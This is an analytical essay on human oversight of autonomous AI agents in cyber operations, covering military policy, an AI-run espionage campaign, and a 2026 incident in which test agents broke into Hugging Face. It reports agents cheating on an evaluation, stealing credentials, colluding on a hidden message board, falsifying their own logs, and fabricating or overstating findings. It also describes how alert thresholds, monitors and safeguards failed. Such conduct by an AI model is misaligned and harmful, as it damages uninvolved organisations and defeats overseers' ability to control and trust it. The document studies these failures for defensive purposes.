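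Stuxnet shows the risk of relying on that review alone. A former official told The Intercept that the NSA added Stuxnet to its own scanning scripts in 2010, after the malware had begun to spread uncontrollably, and that "there were cleanup efforts". A limit on the total number of copies would be hard to enforce because copies on separate networks would have no shared count. But each copy could carry a generation number, and copying could stop at the fifth generation. If every copy made three more, one laptop could lead to at most 364 copies, including the original. The limit would not control whose machines the software reached.

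### What the command and its critics say

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) that all current work has a human in the loop. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, agent teams check in with people daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

The command's Task Force Lexington, formed in April 2026, has planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of AI agents, with the same work roles as people. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the task force trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the Army's network. Eubank says that none has strayed and that the command intends to reduce the guardrails in steps.

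In this account, "human in the loop" covers several kinds of review. The board conducts a rule review of each task. A daily check-in is closer to a sample audit or an inquiry, because an agent can take thousands of actions between meetings. Moving gradually from a sandbox to a real network is sensible and resembles a staged software release, but an agent's good conduct on routine tasks is weak evidence of how it will act when an opponent tries to mislead it. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, followed four harmless ones of the same type.

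The command's separate Project Griffin is for agents that would read the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the agents would respond together with a human operator or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. Defensive agents also give opponents a new target. In Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official warned that if adversaries attack vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed".

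These assurances may not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, which is meant for other people's networks. The command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because such systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation made the narrower point that publicly available AI lacks the world knowledge a soldier uses to recognise when an action is a bad idea.

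Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, asked what path an agent would take to its target. An adversary might control its operation from a hacked American water utility, and an agent that disabled the computers the adversary was using there could disable the utility too. This objection is the hardest to answer because even an agent with better judgement may have no information about who depends on a machine. An officer who approves the target beforehand has not approved every machine the agent passes through to reach it. The Army could require approval for each new organisation whose network an agent enters, but this would work only where the agent can communicate.

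### Which rules apply

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The January 2023 edition, like the 2012 original, excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. While that exclusion stands, the directive does not require a senior review of ECHOTRIBBLE.

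Pentagon policy does require a legal review of new weapons, including cyber capabilities intended as weapons. Section 396 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Pentagon to report the results of those reviews to congressional committees every quarter, and to report any use of such a capability as a weapon within 48 hours, with an exception for covert action. Commanders also need authority for the operation itself. The legal review can prevent the Army from fielding an unlawful tool, and the notice to Congress can prompt an inquiry, but neither requires a person to approve the agent's choice of a machine before the agent attacks it.

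The Army could still borrow the directive's requirement that an autonomous weapon stop, or ask an operator before continuing, if it cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. An agent on an isolated network cannot contact an operator, so it would have to stop. The Army would lose some targets, but the commander's limits would still constrain the agent after launch.

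### The argument that human approval loses

The case for removing approval is that a slower side will lose to a faster one. Army officials consider AI too powerful to set aside when adversaries are already using it, according to Lawrence's report on the command's agents. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The opponent's systems act without waiting for human approval.
2. Approval makes one's own systems substantially slower.
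3. The slower side loses the contest.
4. Approval does not improve decisions enough to make up for the delay.

If all four are true, a side that keeps approval should expect to lose. The first is plausible, but states do not publish their approval procedures, so each side has to guess which approval steps the other has dropped. Acting on that guess can also make it true, because a foreign service that reads ECHOTRIBBLE's requirement for minimal human oversight has a new reason to drop its own approval steps.

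The second premise depends on how long the work takes compared with the approval. Eubank told the conference that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The command gave no details of the task, but it says all its agents' work currently has a human in the loop, so most of that gain apparently came without abandoning oversight. Even if approval added a whole day, the agent would take three days instead of about 180, making it 60 times faster. This defence weakens as agents get faster. If the same task took two hours, a day's wait for approval would be 92% of the total time.

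Whether the slower side loses depends on the phase of the operation. The paces below are rough judgements about typical operations and don't come from any agency.

| Phase | Usual pace | Likely effect of waiting an hour for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Weeks or months | Almost none |
| Breaking in through a newly public flaw | Hours or days | The defender may repair the flaw first |
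| Staying hidden and collecting | Months or years | Usually none |
| Escaping once the defender notices | Seconds or minutes | The intruder may lose its tools and access |
| Blocking an intruder who is copying files | Seconds or minutes | The files are gone |
| Retaliating | No fixed deadline | Usually small |

Most of an espionage operation is spent in the slow phases. Dark Hotel, a hacking group that targeted executives and government agencies in Asia, had probably been active since 2007 by the time Kaspersky exposed some of its operations in 2014. Waiting an hour for approval before each new target would have made little difference over seven years, while a hasty move could have ended the operation much sooner. A state can therefore require human approval in the slow phases without losing much. This doesn't mean that approval makes the spying better, because an automated agent can also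 stay quiet for months and costs less than a human operator.

The argument is much stronger for blocking intruders. INCYBER Forum, a European cybersecurity conference, argues that defences must detect, isolate and correct by themselves, while people set the rules and limits. That is reasonable for a defender's own network, where staff can usually reverse a mistaken block. A side can therefore keep oversight without approving each action.

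Retaliation is the worst place to remove approval. Waiting is better if

(chance of hitting the wrong party without review − chance with review) × cost of hitting the wrong party > cost of waiting.

Suppose review lowers the chance of striking the wrong country from 10% to 4%, and such a strike does harm equivalent to $1 billion. Review is then worth waiting for if the delay does less than $60 million in harm. It often does far less, because an automatic block can stop the original attack in the meantime. Early attribution is sometimes wrong, as it was after an AI-run intrusion in July 2026, and an adversary who knows that a counterattack is automatic has a reason to mislead investigators. The 10% error rate is then not fixed, because a third country that wants two others to fight can attack one of them with the other's tools and trigger an automatic counterattack.

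## An AI-run espionage campaign with human approval steps, 2025

In the best-documented espionage campaign run mostly by AI agents, the attackers' software stopped at several points and waited for a person's approval, although no outside authority could have made them build it that way. People who argue for removing human approval assume that their opponents have already done so, but these attackers had not.

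### The campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group was using the agent to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

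Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, searched what they found and documented each stage so that another operator could take over. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team studying dangerous uses of AI, testified under oath in December 2025 that one operator could do the work of a ten-person team this way. The House Committee on Homeland Security published the transcript as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

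The 80 to 90% figure leaves out the work people first had to do to build the framework, the software that gave the agents their tasks and carried results from one stage to the next. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this step took the most human labour. The attackers also decided during this step where the agents would have to stop.

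### Where the agents waited

A shorter post by Anthropic counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The company's accounts identify four kinds of decision:

| Decision | What the agents had prepared | What the operator settled |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Nothing yet | Whom to attack |
| Move from reconnaissance to exploitation | A survey of the target, the weaknesses found and a recommendation | Whether to break in |
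| Use of stolen credentials | A list of credentials and what each one opened | Whether to use them to go further |
| What to take out | Data sorted by likely intelligence value, with a summary | What to extract and keep |

The first step is closer to a rule review than to an approval gate, because nothing ran until somebody entered a target. The NSA's choice of selectors for TURBINE worked similarly. At the other three steps, an operation already running had to wait for human approval.

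Two of the approval steps came later than their names suggest. The agents had tested the weakness on the target's live systems before an operator approved exploitation. A refusal would have prevented the break-in, but the test could already have alerted the defender. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agents had searched, copied and sorted the data before anyone approved what to take out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that a person directed the last step, the download to the attackers' own machine.

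The approval step for stolen credentials may have been narrower than the table implies. Anthropic says in one place that people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and in another that they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. If the second description is accurate, this step was an exception referral, meaning the agents could move through the network without approval until they reached a particularly sensitive system.

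### Minutes of review for hours of work

Anthropic gives two examples of how long each side of the work took. The human share of the time is

human share = human time ÷ (human time + AI time).

| Task | AI time | Human time | Lowest share | Highest share | Share at the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% | 5.0% |

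The lowest share comes from combining the shortest review with the longest AI run, and the highest from combining the longest review with the shortest run. The midpoint figures are well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's estimate because the operators also had to direct the agents and check their claims outside these examples, but the gap is a reason to treat the tables as illustrations rather than measurements.

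At the midpoints, an operator spends 6 minutes of every 156 on the first task and 12.5 of every 252.5 on the second. One person could in principle supervise 26 operations of the first kind at once, or 20 of the second, if no two needed approval at the same time. This is roughly consistent with one operator replacing a team of ten.

The approval gates must have delayed the attackers more than the tables show. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that reached a gate at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have waited 63 hours for an answer that took ten minutes. The group evidently accepted such delays, which fits the earlier point that most of the time in an espionage operation goes to phases where waiting does little harm.

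In ten minutes, an operator reading 240 words a minute can finish a 2,400-word report. That is enough to see whether the agents are in the right organisation, whether the next step fits the orders, and whether anything contradicts what the operator already knows about the target. The operator may also have time to test one or two claims.

Ten minutes is nowhere near enough for the operator to check the work itself. At their busiest, the agents often made several requests a second. Even at two a second, an hour's work comes to 7,200 requests, and the operator would have to read twelve every second to get through them in ten minutes. The operator instead depends on a summary written by the same system that did the work, so the review fails the test of independent evidence. The review is worst at revealing omissions. If the agents overlooked a valuable archive or set off an alarm without recognising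 it, the operator can't learn this from the summary, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected a request, which would be the most useful fact about these approval steps. Ordinary Claude Code users approved nearly all of its permission requests. Spies deciding whether to break into a ministry surely read requests more carefully than programmers running routine commands, but if GTG-1002 approved everything, the approval steps did little except delay the campaign.

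### False findings from the collector's own agents

The operators had to validate every result because Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", in Anthropic's words. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that the models sometimes reported success when they had failed. Checking the results slowed the operators down, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

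Small error rates add up when one step builds on another. Suppose an agent's report contains ten findings, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An operation that relied on all of them without checking would go wrong about two times in three.

Some errors are easy to catch. A false credential fails as soon as somebody tries it, although the failed attempt may alert the defender. A search of open sources can reveal that a supposed secret is public. Exaggeration is harder to catch. If an agent describes a routine memorandum as evidence of a new weapons programme, the file exists and the quotation may be accurate, so only someone who understands the subject can tell that the description is wrong.

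An intelligence service thus has two sources of false material in its pipeline: the target's deception and its own software's mistakes. The two can look identical in a summary. A reviewer can start by asking for the original file. If there is none, the agents probably invented the finding. A file that does exist may still be a decoy, and settling that takes evidence from outside the target's network. A case officer who doubts a human informant can also ask what the informant stands to gain by lying, but that question doesn't help with an AI model's mistakes, because nobody intended them.

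The agents' unreliability explains only some of the approval gates. Choosing a target depends on what the state wants to know, and even a perfectly accurate agent would need to be told that. Breaking in risks exposing the whole operation, so most organisations would want a responsible person to decide whether to do it. Nobody outside GTG-1002 knows how its members weighed these reasons. The attackers wrote the framework, and Guru and colleagues read the human-directed download as a sign that the attackers wanted to keep the consequential decisions. Graham instead listed the need for approval among the campaign's limitations, as if the technology had imposed it.

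### Does this still hold in 2026?

Agents have become much more capable since September 2025. Whether they invent less is harder to establish, because few tests measure it directly.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a live test on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent outperformed nine of ten human professionals at finding security flaws. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid. AI agents as a group raised more false alarms than the people did. Even a very good agent at the end of 2025 therefore still needed a person or another system to check its findings.

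Later models can also miss real security flaws. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, against a deliberately vulnerable practice website. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of a flaw, reported the flaw, and had a record that supported the report. Under normal conditions, the agents succeeded in 44% to 84% of runs, depending on the task. The researchers then altered some of the website's replies before the agents saw them. On one task, the success rate fell from 44% to zero across 75 runs, although the flaw was still there and another route to the evidence remained open. The agents found nothing, despite taking a median of 14 more actions than in matching normal runs.

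These figures are not rates of fabrication, and stronger models have appeared since. But they expose a weakness in the GTG-1002 arrangement. If the agent finds no way in despite extensive effort, the operator is never asked to approve anything.

Evidence from real attackers is mixed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined logs that attackers left behind when using AI tools. One operator of a bulk-mail scheme, a novice-to-intermediate programmer, knew enough about email to question a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. Another attacker's AI-built tools included functions that did not work as described. Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill still largely determined what AI could achieve, which suggests that catching errors remained part of the attacker's work.

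The most direct comparison is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People still chose targets, decided how to profit from what they stole, and reviewed results, but human involvement otherwise varied widely. A Russian espionage operator made each targeting decision personally, while scheduled jobs collected data from victims' accounts unattended. A Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen agents that gathered public military and government material with no human in the loop.

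The account of these cyber operations does not mention invented findings, which had been prominent ten months earlier. The models may have improved, Anthropic may have written about other things, or attackers may now catch the errors with software. One Russian-speaking criminal group had its system re-test each finding for working access before adding it to a report. A lone French-speaking hacktivist had agents vet the findings of different AI models.

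Automatic re-testing removes much of the original reason for a human approval step. Software can try a credential faster than a person can read about it, and the result does not depend on the first agent's summary. But software cannot establish that a stolen document is genuine or worth having. The approval steps in the middle of the operation are therefore the most likely to disappear, while people continue to choose the targets and judge the stolen material. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so they may understate how far attackers could go with the best AI available.

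Removing a human approval step also doesn't necessarily make an attack worse. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. Autonomy mainly lets the same people attack more targets at lower cost.

### The model provider as a third overseer

Each of GTG-1002's targets could see only what happened on its own network. The operators saw the summaries their agents sent them. Anthropic could see instructions and agent activity across all roughly 30 targets, so it could recognise the attacks as one campaign. It could also ban the accounts.

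This oversight was unusual because the operators reviewed the agents to make the espionage succeed, while the provider reviewed the same agents to stop it. A spy who rents a model from a foreign company gives that company a detailed record of the operation, which is very useful to counterintelligence.

Part of that record existed because the agents had to wait for human approval. Graham told the hearing that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays, and that this supported the attribution. Agents that never waited for approval would have worked through those breaks. The schedule is weak evidence alone, since another country's spies could imitate it. Anthropic also relied on the group's infrastructure and choice of targets, and Klein told CyberScoop that there was further evidence that could not be disclosed.

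Anthropic responded much more slowly than the agents worked. One of its automatic detectors triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The investigation took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the activity was hard to trace and that its separate parts looked harmless until investigators put them together.

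In the roughly 90 office hours of a two-week period, one operator could have completed about 21 extractions one after another, at just over four hours each including the approval, and more in parallel. The provider could limit the campaign but was too late to prevent the first thefts. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some prohibited requests as they arrive. These safeguards act early enough to prevent thefts, but they have to distinguish attackers from security testers doing similar work, so Anthropic runs a verification programme for legitimate defenders.

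Stolen access keys also make misuse harder to spot, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking hacktivist used such keys to run a campaign for a month. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security researcher known as The Grugq asking why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China is doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. Graham says they used the best model they could get. His explanation is simpler and fits an operation that took steps to hide, though it also supports Anthropic's case for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

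Providers cannot monitor a model that an intelligence service runs on its own computers. Graham warned that attacks using such models would be much harder to detect. Ordinary attackers can also switch models easily. Cisco Talos observed one abandon a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Oversight by providers therefore works best against attackers who need the leading commercial models, and it becomes less effective as privately run models catch up.

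### How much evidence Anthropic published

Many security researchers thought the November 2025 report gave too little evidence. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can use to look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report offered no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences could detect. BleepingComputer, in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, reported that it had asked for technical information and received no reply. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

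Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but so did Meta, which released open models. Such an interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not show that the campaign was invented. The day after publishing its post, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the agents had made "thousands of requests per second". They had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

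Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had information-sharing agreements with. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Sharing them privately addresses the complaint that defenders got nothing, but it does not let the public check the account. The September 2026 report did include indicators for several of its cases.

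Later events make the basic story more credible. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), published by a security company, describes several independent cases of commercial models running attacks, including criminal campaigns that used Claude Code for weeks. These cases make Tentler's doubt look much weaker, but they do not confirm the details of GTG-1002, such as the 80 to 90% estimate.

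Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had really accelerated. Outsiders could not learn this from indicators of compromise, which are traces of the intruder rather than records of the operator's decisions. An independent investigator with access to Anthropic's logs could count the approvals, refusals and false findings without publishing the victims' names or the attack methods.

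## AI agents against AI detection: the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

GTG-1002's operators chose their targets and approved each break-in. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. This is the best-documented contest between AI agents and AI detection, because the victim, the source of the attack and a team of outside investigators all published detailed accounts.

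### How a test became an intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model it had trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month.

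The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stresses that no human directed the attack. But people had chosen the goal, the tools and the permissions, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A review of the rules missed a serious problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of these probably had no valid solution. The 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat.

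The agents reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages, and they also used it as an unauthorised message board. Some agents then guessed that Hugging Face stored material about the test, and searched for it with users' credentials they had found exposed online.

### Two timelines

The table lists the agents' actions alongside what people at each company knew. It combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's reconstruction, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. Times are in UTC.

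| Date | What the agents did | People at Hugging Face | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June–5 July | Took over the package server and overloaded it | No known warning | Received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue; rebuilt the server on 5–6 July |
| Thu 9 July | First recovered action at 02:28; took over an outside sandbox as a base | No known warning | Unaware |
| Fri 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | No known warning | Unaware |
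| Sat 11 July | Obtained the first secrets at 04:38; ran the first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 | No urgent call, as far as is known | Unaware |
| Sun 12 July | Spread through internal systems and copied private test data | No urgent call, as far as is known | Unaware |
| Mon 13 July | Copied source code; last recovered action at 14:14 | Cut the agents' access | Unaware |
| 16–17 July | | Announced a breach by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
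| Sun 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | | Received an alert at 12:03; began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| Mon 20 July | | Told OpenAI that it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Realised that its own agents were probably responsible |

People at OpenAI had the first chance to stop the agents, two weeks before Hugging Face lost its first secret. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the alert of 27 June to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The staff had found the right activity and had time to act, but they misjudged its importance. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board a month earlier, yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate its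 significance in early July.

Exactly when anyone at Hugging Face first learned of the attack is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". That points to Monday 13 July, when the security team cut the agents off. If so, up to 58 hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the first human response.

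Security systems had raised alerts sooner, but at the wrong level of severity, according to *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* by Evron, who hosted a briefing by the team. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's AI tools connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. noze places the failure earlier, reporting that nothing connected the signals during the attack. On either account, exception referral failed because the system did not treat the case as an exception. Hugging Face has since promised that a severe signal will page a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

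Paging a responder promptly could have changed the outcome, because the agents took hours to extend their access. They ran a command on a Hugging Face server eleven and a half hours after the first leak. By noze's account, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers six and a half hours later. A responder paged at five on Saturday morning would have had most of the day to cut them off, provided that the first leak had produced a clear enough signal. Only an automatic block could have protected the first secrets, which were on the agents' message board within 26 minutes.

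On 19 July, the agents also used the time between the alert and OpenAI's first attempt to stop the tests to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI's new monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Under that rule, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents began reading the secrets at 14:43. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

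OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company revised the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

### Sorting the alerts and rebuilding the attack

Hugging Face used language models first to separate real signals from everyday noise in its alerts. Most of the agents' attempts failed, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that these failures hid the successful path. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, adds in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that the individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation.

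Weak signals can add up to strong evidence if software combines them. Suppose the odds that an intrusion is under way are one in a million, and each unusual event is twice as likely during an intrusion as at other times. One event raises the odds only to two in a million. Twenty independent events multiply them by 2^20, or about a million, so an intrusion becomes about as likely as not. Software that checked each event separately would never raise an alert. However, one customer's faulty script can also produce twenty unusual events, and software that treats those as independent will raise a false alarm.

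The second task was to reconstruct the attack. While stopping the intrusion, staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox. Analysis agents, also built on language models, then worked through these logs to establish the order of events and list the stolen credentials. According to the company's summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, staff matched the recovered actions to Hugging Face's own records. They identified about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters of related activity. At one minute each, reading them would take

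17,600 actions ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours, or 6,280 clusters ÷ 60 ≈ 105 hours.

One person working forty hours a week would need more than seven weeks to read every action, and ten people working eight-hour days would need nearly four days. Hugging Face says AI did in hours what would usually take days. According to Evron's notes, the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Either estimate is plausible, depending on the size of the team.

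A minute per action is also optimistic, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the leaked secrets. Staff who relied on that scan could have left many stolen credentials in use.

During the attack, human reviewers needed software to find the agents' 17,600 actions before they could read any of them. The actions were mixed in with the ordinary activity of a large platform, and the log that listed them separately was on someone else's computer. Reviewers could have handled the volume once the actions were isolated. The agents averaged about 163 recovered actions an hour, so three people each reading one a minute could have kept up. Saturday, the busiest day, would have required six.

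Hugging Face initially said its analysis separated "genuine impact from decoy activity". Later accounts suggest much of the misleading material was accidental. Evron describes a lot of invented output in the agents' traces and says investigating it wasted a lot of the defenders' time. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered test code looked just like real rootkits (malware that conceals an intruder's control of a machine).

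Rebuilding is expensive, but it works even if nobody can tell which traces are genuine. An intelligence analyst whose documents may include false ones has no equivalent remedy, because the analyst's job is to learn which are true.

### When the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused a large part of the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

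Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Running it there also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

Unlike in the GTG-1002 case, where a provider's oversight helped the victims, providers' safeguards hindered the victim in this intrusion. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Applying to a verification programme such as Anthropic's during an attack would take time. Hugging Face does not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

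Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to run its own model, since hosting models is its business. A hospital would find this much harder. An intelligence service could probably afford it, but might worry that a model from a rival country would overlook certain evidence. Running the model on its own computers would protect its data but wouldn't resolve that worry.

### An inquiry with unreliable records

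OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. Two of them, Wijk and Cotra, work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

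After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds abandoned other projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. A defender who stopped one agent would have achieved little, because the others already had its methods and the stolen credentials.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours, or 34 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

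They call these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

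The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a different model would have reduced the risk of undetected lies, though not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

Some of the findings have stronger support. To check whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check worked because it compared two separate records that should have agreed.

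The records were still vulnerable to tampering. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, affecting about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were small tests, but they could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but could not rule it out. A copy that the agents could not reach would have removed this doubt.

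Investigators disagreed about the intrusion even with good records. Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI's first confirms such control at 11:34. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. An intelligence service investigating a rival's agents would seldom have access to their reasoning, so its account of their purpose would be even less certain.

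The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside their agreed scope. The timeline of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore depends largely on the company's own account.

### The source did not recognise itself

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know whose agents they were and suggested that they ran on either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open model. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

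OpenAI did not know who was behind the breach either. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried that it was a victim itself. Two days later it discovered agents attacking its own systems but saw no connection with the breach. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its investigation, asked the company to revoke them, and learned that it had already done so because of the breach.

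Hugging Face knew which credentials its attacker had stolen, and OpenAI had found some of the same credentials among files that its agents had stored on another service. This match was much stronger evidence than the style of the attack, which another group could have imitated. The companies were willing to talk to each other, and they discovered the match through a routine warning, eleven days after the first recovered action and a week after the attack had ended.

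If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, an honest answer would have been no. Governments that receive a denial usually ask whether the other side is lying, but when autonomous agents are involved, they also have to ask whether it knows what its agents have done.

Anthropic had this problem as well as OpenAI. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised real organisations, two of which had not noticed.

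### What an automatic reprisal would have hit

If Hugging Face had run a system that struck back automatically, as Snowden said MonsterMind might, the nearest targets would have been other people's computers and accounts. The agents had no servers of their own and worked through these.

| Apparent source | Owner | Likely effect of a counterattack |
|---|---|---|
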